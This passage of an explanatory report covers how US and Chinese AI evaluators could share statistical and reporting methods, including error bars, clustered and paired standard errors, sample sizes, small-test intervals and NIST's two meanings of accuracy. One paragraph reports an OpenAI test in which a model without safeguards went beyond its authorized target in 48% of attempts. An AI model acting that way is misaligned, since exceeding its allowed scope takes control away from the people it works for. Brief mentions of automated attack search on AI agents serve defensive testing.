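# Sharing statistical and reporting methods for AI evaluations between the United States and China

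## What AI evaluators measure and what they could share

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Government bodies and state-backed institutes in the United States and China run such tests on advanced models and publish only some of the results. Much of the work concerns particular dangers, such as whether a model can help someone break into a computer network. Other parts of the work would be the same for any danger, such as deciding how many questions to ask, calculating the margin of error on a score, and describing a test so that another team can repeat it. Whether the two countries could share these statistical and reporting methods is a separate question from whether they could share the tests.

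### One test, from question to report

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. The US government's AI evaluation body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it within weeks. One line of results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is enough to show how a test works.

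GPQA Diamond is a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule. Each question, or item, is a multiple-choice problem in biology, chemistry or physics, written by someone with doctoral-level expertise. The Diamond set includes only items that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. A program gives the model each item and compares the chosen option with the answer key. The score is the percentage of correct answers, and GLM-5.2 scored 91.4.

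To get that number, CAISI chose to download the model and run it on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's online service. It picked a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own users, and it used the developer's recommended settings. It then checked this setup by reproducing the scores Z.ai had reported for GPQA Diamond and a mathematics test.

CAISI reports the result in its table as 91.4 ± 2.0. The second number is the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the true value due to chance. Suppose a model would get 80% right on an endless supply of questions of some kind, and an evaluator asks it 100 of them. The score might be 77 with one set of questions and 85 with another, and the standard error for a test of that size is 4 points. An evaluator who has seen only a single score of 80 can state a 95% confidence interval, which extends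 about two standard errors to either side, here from 72 to 88. If many evaluators each drew their own 100 questions and computed an interval this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true value.

The same step gives GLM-5.2 a range of roughly 87.5 to 95.3. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, scored 90.4 ± 2.1 on the same benchmark, so GLM-5.2's one-point lead could easily be due to chance.

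In the executive summary, CAISI makes the much broader claim that GLM-5.2's overall capabilities resemble those of GPT-5.2, a US model from December 2025. To draw that conclusion from single items, CAISI fitted a statistical model to the results of 35 AI models on 15 benchmarks. The technique, item response theory, comes from the study of human exams. CAISI assigns each AI model a capability θ and each item a difficulty δ, and assumes that the AI model succeeds with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On the scale of CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one AI model solves a task half the time, a model 400 points ahead would solve it about 91% of the time.

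Chance is only one reason why two teams might get different scores. CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics benchmarks, and without it the scores were 5–10% lower. The standard errors on GLM-5.2's mathematics scores are between 0.8 and 1.4 points, so the prompt changed the scores several times more than chance typically would, and the error bars in the table do not cover this difference. Evaluators use the term "elicitation" for the prompts, tools, computing budget and other effort that go into getting a model's best performance. CAISI's scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, tend to be lower than other evaluators', which CAISI thinks is probably because of differences in prompts, supporting software and computing budget.

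A result is reproducible if another team that follows the report obtains the same result within its stated uncertainty. If CAISI had left the mathematics prompt out of its report, a second team could have done everything else correctly and still failed to reproduce the result.

A reporting standard is an agreed list of what a test report must state, and in what form. The form matters because a ± sign can mean different things. CAISI's bar charts show standard errors, while its charts of progress over time show 95% confidence intervals, which are about twice as wide. The chart captions make this clear, but the caption of the results table doesn't define the sign. A reader who took ± 2.0 for a 95% interval would think the score about twice as precise as it is. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a CAISI research post, Keller, Steed and Bergman complain that some presentations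 of benchmark results have no error bars at all, and that reports often lack the details a reader needs to judge whether a measurement is valid.

### Who the evaluators are

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. By late October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump signed an order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" in government usage. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced the order. Most of the center's published work carries the name CAISI.

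CAISI is an expert body without regulatory power. Developers work with it under voluntary agreements, and it cannot stop a release. It is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Its job goes beyond technical work. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the official mission page, the center assesses "adversary" systems and the state of international competition, and works with NIST staff to secure US dominance of international standards. A Chinese institute invited to agree on methods with CAISI would therefore have reason for caution.

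Other agencies supply knowledge of particular threats. CAISI chairs a taskforce on testing AI for national security risks. A March briefing by NIST (2026) lists its members as the Departments of Homeland Security, Energy and War, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. Some of these agencies test in secret. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that the Energy Department's nuclear security arm has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risks in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. An executive order of June 2, 2026 directed the Treasury, the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of advanced models. The NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

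China's official counterpart is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which appeared in February 2025 around the Paris AI summit. It is a network of existing institutions and does not test models. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, concluded that its main function was to represent China in international discussions. They found its leaders' claim to government support credible, though its exact relationship with the government was unclear. According to *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, CnAISDA had no dedicated staff or budget of its own in its early days.

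Some members of CnAISDA evaluate models, including the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research academy under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. Singer and colleagues describe tests by members that range from checking for outputs that would harm China's national image to checking whether a model could advise someone on making dangerous chemicals. They add that the quality of these evaluations is sometimes hard to judge from outside. The power to decide whether a model may go on the market lies mainly with the Cyberspace Administration of China, which requires security assessments from the developers of large language models. Neither CAICT nor Shanghai AI Laboratory has that power.

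CAISI is a government agency that tests models, while the Chinese body with the mandate to talk to foreigners leaves testing to its members. Asia Society sees a gap between expertise and authority in both capitals, and notes that US officials, including those at CAISI, have so far not engaged seriously with China's AI safety community. The United States has a forum for comparing methods with other governments, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network). The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists nine countries and the European Union as the Network's members, but not China.

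### Kinds of evaluation knowledge

Evaluators hold several kinds of knowledge, and sharing them would expose very different amounts. From the least exposing to the most, they are:

1. Statistical and reporting methods. These include formulas for error bars, rules on how many items to use and lists of what a report must contain. NIST publishes such guidance and invites comments from anyone. The latest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), appeared on November 24 and deals with measuring how much AI adds to what a person could do without it.
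2. Test software. These are the programs that put items to a model, give it tools and record what it does. CAISI ran many of its GLM-5.2 tests on Inspect, a public framework from Britain's AI Security Institute, and it has released code of its own for testing whether attackers can hijack AI agents.
3. Published scores, such as GLM-5.2's 91.4.
4. Private test items and threat details. CAISI keeps back PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in a different programming language, and a set of 30 malicious requests for help with cyberattacks.
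5. Access to unreleased models. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some of them on models that the public had never seen. Developers often hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and the agreements allow for testing in classified settings.

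This ordering is an analytical device that no treaty uses, but American conduct in 2026 fits it fairly well. At the end of June, a Republican senator wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on advanced models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The GLM-5.2 assessment still came out, dated July. ABC News reported that by November the center had stopped publishing its research, yet the draft guidance on uplift went out for public comment that month. The government became much more guarded about scores and cyber benchmarks but kept publishing methods.

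The order is rough, and some cases don't fit it. CAISI has built software that automatically searches for attacks on AI agents, keeping and refining the ones that work. This software is far more dangerous to share than most published scores, because anyone who obtained it would have an attack tool. A score for an open-weight model exposes very little if the benchmark is public, since any competent laboratory can download the model and the benchmark and run the test.

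### Three meanings of "sensitive"

Officials who call evaluation knowledge sensitive may have any of three worries, and a disclosure that is harmless in one of these respects can be harmful in another.

One worry is that sharing reveals what a country's models can do. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, revealed something about an American one. It included results from ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4, and CAISI printed for comparison the 57.2 scored by Anthropic's Mythos Preview with some of its safeguards switched off. The report therefore gave all its readers, including those in China, a measure of how far ahead the American model was at a skill with military uses.

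Evaluation knowledge can also reveal what a government worries about. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark developed with CAISI, made up of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. A company executive told FedScoop that Scale asked which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry (*Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). That choice hints at official priorities, and the full list of questions would reveal more. The US cyber benchmark is secret for a similar reason. Asia Society explains that publishing the level of ability at which the government starts to worry could give away information about American offensive and defensive cyber operations. In China, a list of the outputs that evaluators treat as harmful to the national image would likewise reveal the state's political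 worries.

The last worry is that sharing could help a rival build better models. The clearest case is private test items, because a developer who obtained them could train on them, either to inflate a score or to practise the skill itself. The same Scale executive pointed out that models already learn the tests that circulate widely. Published research can also help a rival. Budd argued that CAISI should be allowed to publish because its work strengthens American developers of models and benchmarks, but Chinese developers can read that work too.

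A formula for a standard error contains no scores or information about threats, so the first two worries barely apply to it. The third is harder to dismiss, because developers also use tests to decide which version of a model to keep, and better statistics improve those decisions. These worries became a practical matter in May 2026. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* reports that China announced that month that the two presidents had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. What would either government give away by sharing its statistical and reporting methods, and what would evaluators in both countries gain by agreeing on them?

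## Error bars and sample sizes in Anthropic's 2024 paper

Much of the recent work on error bars for AI tests builds on *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a paper by a researcher at Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. The paper gives formulas for the uncertainty of a single score, for the uncertainty of the difference between two models, and for the number of items a test needs. The mathematics was already established in statistical theory and other experimental sciences, but Miller complained that AI developers had largely ignored it. They printed the highest score in bold and often didn't check whether chance could explain the lead. Meta's report on its Llama 3 models was an exception in giving confidence intervals, but Miller judged that some were probably too narrow and others too wide.

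One invented example can illustrate all the formulas. A benchmark has 200 items. Model A solves 160 of them, or 80%, and Model B solves 148, or 74%. An evaluator wants to know whether A is really better than B at this kind of task.

### Items as a sample

If the evaluator cared only about these 200 items, the choice of items would add no uncertainty. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this case to a driving theory test whose questions anyone can read in advance. Evaluators usually care about a wider skill, though, so Miller assumes that the items were drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population of possible items. The score on the 200 items is then an estimate of the score on that population. NIST built a 2026 report around the difference between measuring the score on a fixed set of items and estimating the score on the wider population.

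Few benchmarks meet the assumption of random sampling. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks drew any of their items at random from a defined set of tasks. More than a quarter used readily available data, which can skew a score in ways that Miller's interval does not measure, because it covers only chance variation. AIME, for instance, is a mathematics exam taken without calculators, so its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on them would not predict how well it handles larger numbers, where language models struggle.

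### The standard error of a score

Each item scores 1 if the model solves it and 0 if it doesn't. Let p be the share of the whole population of items that the model would solve, which is also the average score. A randomly drawn item has probability p of scoring 1, which is 1 − p above the average, and probability 1 − p of scoring 0, which is p below it. The variance is the average squared distance from the average score, so it equals p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p).

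When items are independent, their variances add up, so the number of items solved out of n has a variance of np(1 − p). The score is that number divided by n. Dividing by n divides the variance by n² and leaves p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The evaluator doesn't know p and uses the observed score instead. For Model A this gives √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028, or 2.8 points. Miller then calculates an interval using the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent draws roughly follows a bell curve. About 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre, so Model A's interval is 80 ± 5.5, or 74.5 to 85.5. Model B has a standard error of 3.1 points and an interval from 67.9 to 80.1. Because n is under a square root, halving a standard error takes four times as many items.

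When a benchmark gives partial credit, its scores bunch more closely around the average than right-or-wrong scores do, so p(1 − p) overstates the variance. Miller's general formula uses the variance of the observed scores instead, and the Inspect software has a built-in function for it. Meta used the p(1 − p) formula throughout its Llama 3 report, which made its intervals too wide on partial-credit tests.

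### Related items

Variances add up only if the items are independent, which they often aren't. Reading tests include several questions about one passage, and multilingual tests include the same question in many languages. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all of its questions wrong, so a fifth question adds little information to the first four.

Miller's correction is the clustered standard error, a technique from the social sciences. The evaluator takes every pair of items within the same group, multiplies the two items' distances from the overall score, adds up the products and divides by n². The result goes on top of the ordinary variance:

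SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on two different items in one group, s̄ is the overall score, and the sum counts each pair in both orders. A pair adds to the sum if the model gets both items right or both wrong, and subtracts from it if the model gets only one right.

Suppose the 200 items are really 40 passages with five questions each. If success on one question is independent of success on the others about the same passage, Model A's standard error stays at 2.8 points. If the model always gets all five right or all five wrong, the test in effect has only 40 items and the standard error is 6.3 points. With a correlation of 0.5 within passages, the standard error is about 4.9 points and the interval is ±9.6 points.

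Miller tried the correction on results from Anthropic's own models. On DROP, a reading benchmark with 9,622 questions in 588 groups, the standard error tripled, from 0.44 to 1.34 points. It nearly doubled on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages, and barely changed on RACE-H, another reading benchmark. An evaluator can't tell in advance how much the correction will change the standard error, so the advice is to compute it whenever items come in groups and to report the number of groups alongside the number of items.

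The correction also has a weakness. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested it on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that produces many variants of each school mathematics problem from a template. Qiu had a small mathematics model answer the problems, then drew thousands of simulated 100-problem tests from the results. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. In the second case, the ordinary 95% interval was just as narrow as in the first and contained the true score only 51% of the time.

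Qiu then recomputed the intervals by resampling whole templates, the simulation counterpart of Miller's formula. With ten templates, this raised the share of intervals containing the true score to 85%, still well short of 95%. On SWE-bench Verified, the share was 53% for tests of 40 software repairs from two code repositories. It was zero for tests from a single repository, because a sample from one repository can't show how much repositories differ.

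The correlation between items from the same source, ρ, has to be estimated from other data, and Qiu used earlier results. If each source supplies m items, the evaluator multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), a formula survey statisticians have used since the 1960s. With ρ estimated from separate data, the widened intervals contained the true score 93–98% of the time. On SWE-bench Verified, the public results of three earlier systems predicted the spread of a typical new system's scores nearly as well as those of ten. The method worked only for scores based on single attempts, and ρ differs from model to model. Still, evaluators have a reason to publish item-level results on public benchmarks, since each set helps others plan their tests.

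### Asking the same item again

Chance enters a score in two ways. The evaluator happened to draw these items, and the model happened to give these answers. Language models usually vary their answers, so Model A might fail an item tomorrow that it solved today. Miller splits the variance of the score into two parts:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²])/n

The model has a long-run success rate x on each item, and Var(x) measures how much that rate differs between items. The other term, E[σ²], is the variance of the model's answers to a single item, averaged over all items. If the model answers each item K times and the evaluator averages the results, the second term shrinks to E[σ²]/K, but Var(x) does not change.

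Miller calculates the effect of repeating questions on a benchmark where success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Var(x) is then 1/12, and E[σ²], the variance from randomness in the model's answers, is 1/6, or two thirds of the total. Asking each question twice cuts the total variance by a third, asking four times cuts it by half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. If Model A's variance split in the same proportions, four answers to each of the 200 items would lower its standard error from 2.8 to 2.0 points, and unlimited answers would lower it to 1.6. An evaluator who treated the 800 answers as 800 separate items would get 1.4, which is too low because four answers to one item form a group, just as five questions on one passage do.

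For tests in which the model answers without reasoning first, the evaluator can use the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer as the score. This eliminates the second term.

Miller advises against lowering the model's "temperature", the setting that controls how much its answers vary, to reduce this variation. Suppose the success rates on a set of true-or-false items are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At zero temperature the model always gives its likelier answer, so every item becomes a certain success or a certain failure. E[σ²] falls from 1/6 to 0, but Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is unchanged, and averaging repeated answers to each item can no longer reduce it. Changing the temperature can also shift the score itself. Wang later found the predicted shift in variance in real data. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about computer code, variation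 in the model's answers dominated at a temperature of 0.8 and differences between items dominated at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

Miller did not measure how much repeated answers help in practice. Wang, a researcher at Meta, did so by comparing more than 100,000 pairs of models. When two models take the same test, variation in their answers to the same question usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of questions does. Asking each question several times is therefore usually worthwhile, though it doesn't measure the effect of a different prompt.

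### Comparing two models on the same items

Model A leads Model B by 6 points. The simplest way to judge the lead is to treat the two scores as if they came from separate tests. The variance of a difference between independent scores is the sum of their variances, so the standard error is √(2.8² + 3.1²) = 4.2 points and the interval is 6 ± 8.2, or −2.2 to 14.2. Because the interval includes zero, the lead could easily be luck on this analysis.

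But both models took the same 200 items, and the item-by-item results contain more than the totals do:

| | Model B solves it | Model B fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Model A solves it | 138 items | 22 items |
| Model A fails it | 10 items | 30 items |

On 168 items, both models succeeded or both failed. Differences in difficulty among these items add to the uncertainty of each model's score but cancel out of the difference between the scores. A paired comparison scores each item +1 if only A solved it (22 items), −1 if only B solved it (10 items) and 0 otherwise. The average is 12/200, or 6 points, as before. The average squared score is 32/200 = 0.16, and subtracting 0.06² leaves a variance of 0.156. The standard error is √(0.156/200), or 2.8 points, which gives an interval of 6 ± 5.5, or 0.5 to 11.5. The paired analysis therefore detects a difference that the unpaired one missed, with no extra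 testing.

The interval excludes zero only narrowly. Wang checks results of this kind against the sign test, which looks only at the items on which the models differ. A fair coin tossed 32 times would split 22 to 10 or more unevenly in 5.01% of cases, just above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Two evaluators with identical data could therefore report opposite verdicts, one from the interval and one from the sign test, if they had not agreed on a method beforehand. Reporting the interval is less misleading than reporting a verdict, because readers can see how close the lower end is to zero.

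Pairing helps more when the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same items. In the example, the correlation between their item scores is 0.56. Miller calls the improvement "free" and recommends pairing wherever practicable. Wang measured the gain on HumanEval, a programming benchmark with 164 items. For two models that each score about 50%, the gap needed for significance is 11 points in an unpaired comparison of single answers, 8 points with pairing, and between 2 and 4 points with pairing and repeated answers. Wang also found that on many benchmarks the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score. Models A and B fit this rule of thumb, since both standard errors are 2.8 points.

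Readers need more than each model's score and standard error to calculate a paired interval. GLM-5.2 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by one point on GPQA Diamond, but readers can calculate only the unpaired interval, about ±5.7 points, from the two standard errors in CAISI's table. An evaluator with both models' item-level results can publish the correlation between their scores, as Miller suggests, alongside the difference and its interval. Readers can calculate the paired standard error from that correlation and the two ordinary standard errors, so they can judge how reliable the lead is without seeing which items either model failed. If an American laboratory had tested one model and a Chinese laboratory the other, neither could calculate the correlation until one of them shared its item-level results.

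### How many items a test needs

An evaluator who plans a test can work backwards from the difference that matters. Statistical power is the chance that the test detects a difference of a given size, and a common target is 80%. For a paired comparison Miller's formula comes down to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V/δ²

where δ is the difference to detect and V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%. The 0.84 gives the 80% power, because 80% of a bell curve lies below a point 0.84 standard errors above its centre. V includes the wavering of both models' answers, so repeated answers lower it.

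In the example, V is about 0.16, so detecting a 3-point gap takes 7.85 × 0.16/0.03², or about 1,400 items. Miller gets 969 for the same gap because he assumes that a model's score on an item doesn't vary between repeated runs, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 items. Because the gap, δ, is squared, halving it quadruples the number of items needed.

The formula also shows that a 200-item test would detect a true 6-point lead for Model A only about 57% of the time, so the evaluator in the example was somewhat lucky. The smallest gap such a test can detect with 80% power is nearly 8 points. A finding of "no significant difference" on 200 items therefore rules out very little, and readers can see this only if the report states the smallest gap the test could have detected. If nobody can write more items, collecting several answers per item helps. Miller calculates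 that on a 198-item benchmark, ten answers per item instead of one would cut the smallest detectable gap from 13.2 points to 7.5.

### Tests with fewer than a few hundred items

The bell curve is an approximation that improves as n grows, and many tests of advanced models are small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, give three examples: a machine-learning engineering benchmark with 75 competitions, an AIME exam with 15 problems, and FrontierMath, with about 300 problems in 23 categories, some of which contain fewer than three problems. Expert items are expensive to produce, and one set of 510 annotated legal contracts cost an estimated $2 million. Bowyer and colleagues accept Miller's case for error bars but argue that his formulas produce bad ones at these sample sizes.

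They tested this by simulation, so the true success rates were known. They drew 100 true rates uniformly between 0 and 1, and for each rate they generated 200 sets of results at each of four test sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items). That made 80,000 simulated tests, and they repeated all of this five times. For each test they computed an interval and checked whether it contained the true rate. The standard intervals contained it too rarely at all four sizes. Even with 100 items, the nominal 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, a popular method that resamples the observed results, also did poorly. So did the clustered and paired versions of the standard formula on small tests.

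The shortfall of 2.5 percentage points, which Bowyer and colleagues call "fairly catastrophic", is an average over all success rates, and the formula is least accurate near 0% and 100%. If a model solves nothing, √(0 × 1/n) is 0 and the interval is 0 ± 0, as though the evaluator were certain. The interval also has zero width if the model solves everything. Bowyer and colleagues found zero-width intervals in real results from a 20-item test of tool use, along with others that extended past 100%.

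For a single model they recommend the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The standard method computes the standard error once, from the observed score. Wilson's method considers every possible true rate θ, computes the standard error for a model with that rate, and keeps θ if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The interval consists of the rates it keeps. It always stays between 0 and 100%, and it doesn't shrink to zero width when the score is 0.

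The choice of interval hardly matters for Model A's score of 160 out of 200. The standard interval is 74.5% to 85.5%, and Wilson's is 73.9% to 85.0%. The choice matters more for a score of 16 out of 20, which is also 80%. The standard interval is then 62.5% to 97.5%, and Wilson's is 58.4% to 91.9%, which allows for a noticeably weaker model.

The other recommendation is a Bayesian interval. The evaluator starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, then updates on the results. After s successes and f failures, the probabilities follow a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f, and the middle 95% of that distribution is the interval. Similar methods extend to paired comparisons and grouped items, where Bowyer and colleagues found no ready-made alternative that worked as well on small tests. They also reran their simulations with true rates that did not match the starting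 assumption, which critics of Bayesian methods consider arbitrary, and the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the standard ones.

They decline to give a number of items above which the standard formula is safe, because they say it depends on the case. They would use the better methods for tests of every size, since these take one line of code and work just as well on large tests. This would be a sensible rule for the United States and China to adopt, because they would not have to negotiate a cut-off.

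### What zero successes can show

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often small. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, notes that a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars, which pushes evaluators to use fewer tasks. Evaluators also hope the model will score zero, and the standard formula for error bars doesn't work at that score.

Suppose a model fails in all 50 of its attempts at a harmful task. If its true success rate were p, the chance of 50 failures in a row would be (1 − p)⁵⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 5.8%, so a true rate of about 6% is still compatible with the result by the usual standard. This 5.8% is a one-sided upper limit. The 95% Wilson interval, which splits its 5% error between the upper and lower limits, extends to 7.1%. At a rate of 6%, someone who can retry without limit would probably succeed within a few dozen attempts. To bring the one-sided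 limit below 1%, an evaluator needs about 300 attempts without a success.

If a model fails all 50 attempts, the standard 95% interval is 0 ± 0, and the report would put the risk at zero. But a model with a true success rate of 2% has a 36% chance of failing all 50. The interval would therefore exclude the true rate in more than a third of such tests, when a 95% interval should do so only about 5% of the time.

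The uncertainty is greater when attempts are related. If the 50 attempts were ten tries at each of five tasks, and the model either always or never succeeds at a given task, the evaluator has only five independent results. Five failures out of five are compatible with success on as many as 45% of such tasks. Miller's clustered formula does not reflect this uncertainty, because it also gives a standard error of zero when every score is zero.

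OpenAI tested whether a model that faces a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. Almost any reasonable number of attempts would be enough to show that the newer model did better, but showing that its true rate is close to zero takes many more. A result of 0 out of 50 leaves room for a true rate of nearly 6%, and 0 out of 1,000 leaves room for 0.3%. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added in a correction that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". Even a very large test would not establish this, because the bound applies only to situations like the ones tested.

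### What developers report now

Bean and colleagues found that 16.0% of the 445 benchmark papers they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Nearly all of those papers came out before Miller's, so the figure reflects the practice he set out to change and can't be used to judge whether he succeeded. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a 2026 blog post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, says that statistical methods have been adopted unevenly since Miller's paper.

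Error bars have become more common. CAISI prints a standard error beside its scores, much as Miller proposed. Anthropic, Miller's employer, says the net accuracy of its model Mythos 5.1 on factual questions is slightly below that of Mythos 5 but "within error bars". However, the term, like the ± sign, can mean different things. Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, looked at recent charts and found that DeepMind gave standard errors, Scale AI labelled its bars only as a "range", and Epoch AI labelled its bars in just two views of the data. METR was the only organisation Arawjo came across that used 95% confidence intervals.

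Anthropic labelled some of its error bars "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems", and Arawjo could not tell whether they were standard errors or intervals. The wording also suggests that the bars capture variation in the model's answers to each problem but not variation from the choice of problems. Wang criticises the makers of Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 tasks for AI agents, for reporting intervals with the same omission. The choice of tasks could matter a great deal on a benchmark that small.

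Arawjo mainly argues that people misread error bars on charts. A bar of one standard error to either side has only about a 68% chance of capturing the true value, yet readers treat it as close to certain and take two bars that don't overlap as proof of a difference. Arawjo would still print standard errors in the text but would draw 95% intervals, preferably with edges that fade out, because a hard edge can lead readers to think that only the values inside are possible.

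The choice of error bar changes how the comparison between models A and B looks. With bars of one standard error, the bottom of A's bar is at 77.2 and the top of B's is at 77.1, so A looks like the clear winner. With 95% intervals, the bars overlap from 74.5 to 80.1 and the lead looks like noise. The paired interval, 0.5 to 11.5, supports neither impression. Separate bars can't show it, because it depends on how the two models did on the same items. Arawjo's change would stop readers from seeing differences that aren't there, but it would also hide some real ones. A report claiming that one model beats another needs Miller's extra line, which gives the difference, its paired interval and the number of items behind it.

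## NIST's 2026 report on two meanings of accuracy

In February 2026 the US government's evaluators published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The report distinguishes two meanings of a score such as "80% correct". Benchmark accuracy is what the model would average on exactly the items in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is what it would average on all the similar items that the benchmark might have contained. The best estimate is usually about the same for both, but the margins of error differ.

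### One set of answers, two intervals

Model A from the earlier example solves 80% of a 200-item benchmark. Suppose it answers every item ten times. It always succeeds on 120 items and succeeds about half the time on each of the other 80.

If the evaluator repeated the test with the same items, only the 80 uncertain ones could change the score. Each answer to an uncertain item has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and answers to the other items have none, so the average variance across the 200 items is 0.10. Averaging ten answers per item reduces this to 0.01. The standard error is therefore √(0.01/200), or 0.7 percentage points, and the interval for benchmark accuracy is 80% ± 1.4 points.

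A fresh set of 200 items from the same population might include 110 or 130 that Model A always solves. Success rates of 100% and 50% are 20 points above and 30 below the average, so the variance between items is 0.6 × 0.2² + 0.4 × 0.3² = 0.06. Adding the 0.01 from before gives a standard error of √(0.07/200), or 1.9 points, and an interval of 80 ± 3.7 for generalized accuracy. More answers per item would shrink the first interval towards zero but could not narrow this one below ±3.4.

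Now suppose that Model C takes the same test and scores 77%:

| | Model C always succeeds | Model C succeeds half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Model A always succeeds | 88 items | 32 items |
| Model A succeeds half the time | 20 items | 60 items |

Model A's lead in benchmark accuracy is 3 ± 2.0 points, so it is almost certainly better on these 200 items. Its lead in generalized accuracy is 3 ± 4.1 points, an interval that includes zero. Model C is more reliable on 20 of the items, and another benchmark might contain more items of that kind. According to NIST's *New Report*, an official summary of the work, some pairs of real models may also differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

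NIST lets evaluators choose either meaning of accuracy but asks them to state clearly which one they report. Otherwise, an American laboratory could publish 80 ± 1.4 and a Chinese laboratory 80 ± 3.7 from identical data, and readers would think the American test was far more precise.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, published that July, doesn't label its error bars in this way. The ± 2.0 for GPQA Diamond matches the ordinary formula for a score of 91.4% on 198 questions, so it describes generalized accuracy. On OTIS-AIME, a set of 30 mathematics problems, GLM-5.2's score of 98.6 ± 0.8 fits 207 correct answers out of 210. This suggests that CAISI ran each problem seven times and counted every attempt as a separate item. If so, the error bar may be too narrow for generalized accuracy. For example, if all three failures came on the same problem, the standard error should be 1.4 rather than 0.8.

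### How the methods compared

Keller and colleagues tested 22 advanced language models, all accessed through online services, on three public benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in many languages). They also ran simulations and compared three ways of calculating an interval.

The first method is the simple average with the ordinary standard error. This standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but much too large for benchmark accuracy, because it includes uncertainty about the choice of items. An evaluator with one answer per item can't do much about this, since they can't tell from a single success whether the model would succeed again.

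NIST's "regression-free" method uses several answers per item, as in the example of Model A. *scBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on single-cell genetics data, uses a similar method. Each agent attempts 394 problems three times, and the interval is calculated from the spread of the 394 per-problem averages, so it describes generalized accuracy.

The third method is a generalized linear mixed model, which is widely used in other fields but seldom in AI evaluation. On GPQA Diamond, it gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy than the regression-free method or the simple average, though all three gave similar scores. It was also more precise than the regression-free method in the simulations, as long as its assumptions suited the data.

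### The mixed model step by step

In its simplest form, a mixed model for right-or-wrong items has three lines:

yᵢⱼ ~ Bernoulli(pᵢⱼ)

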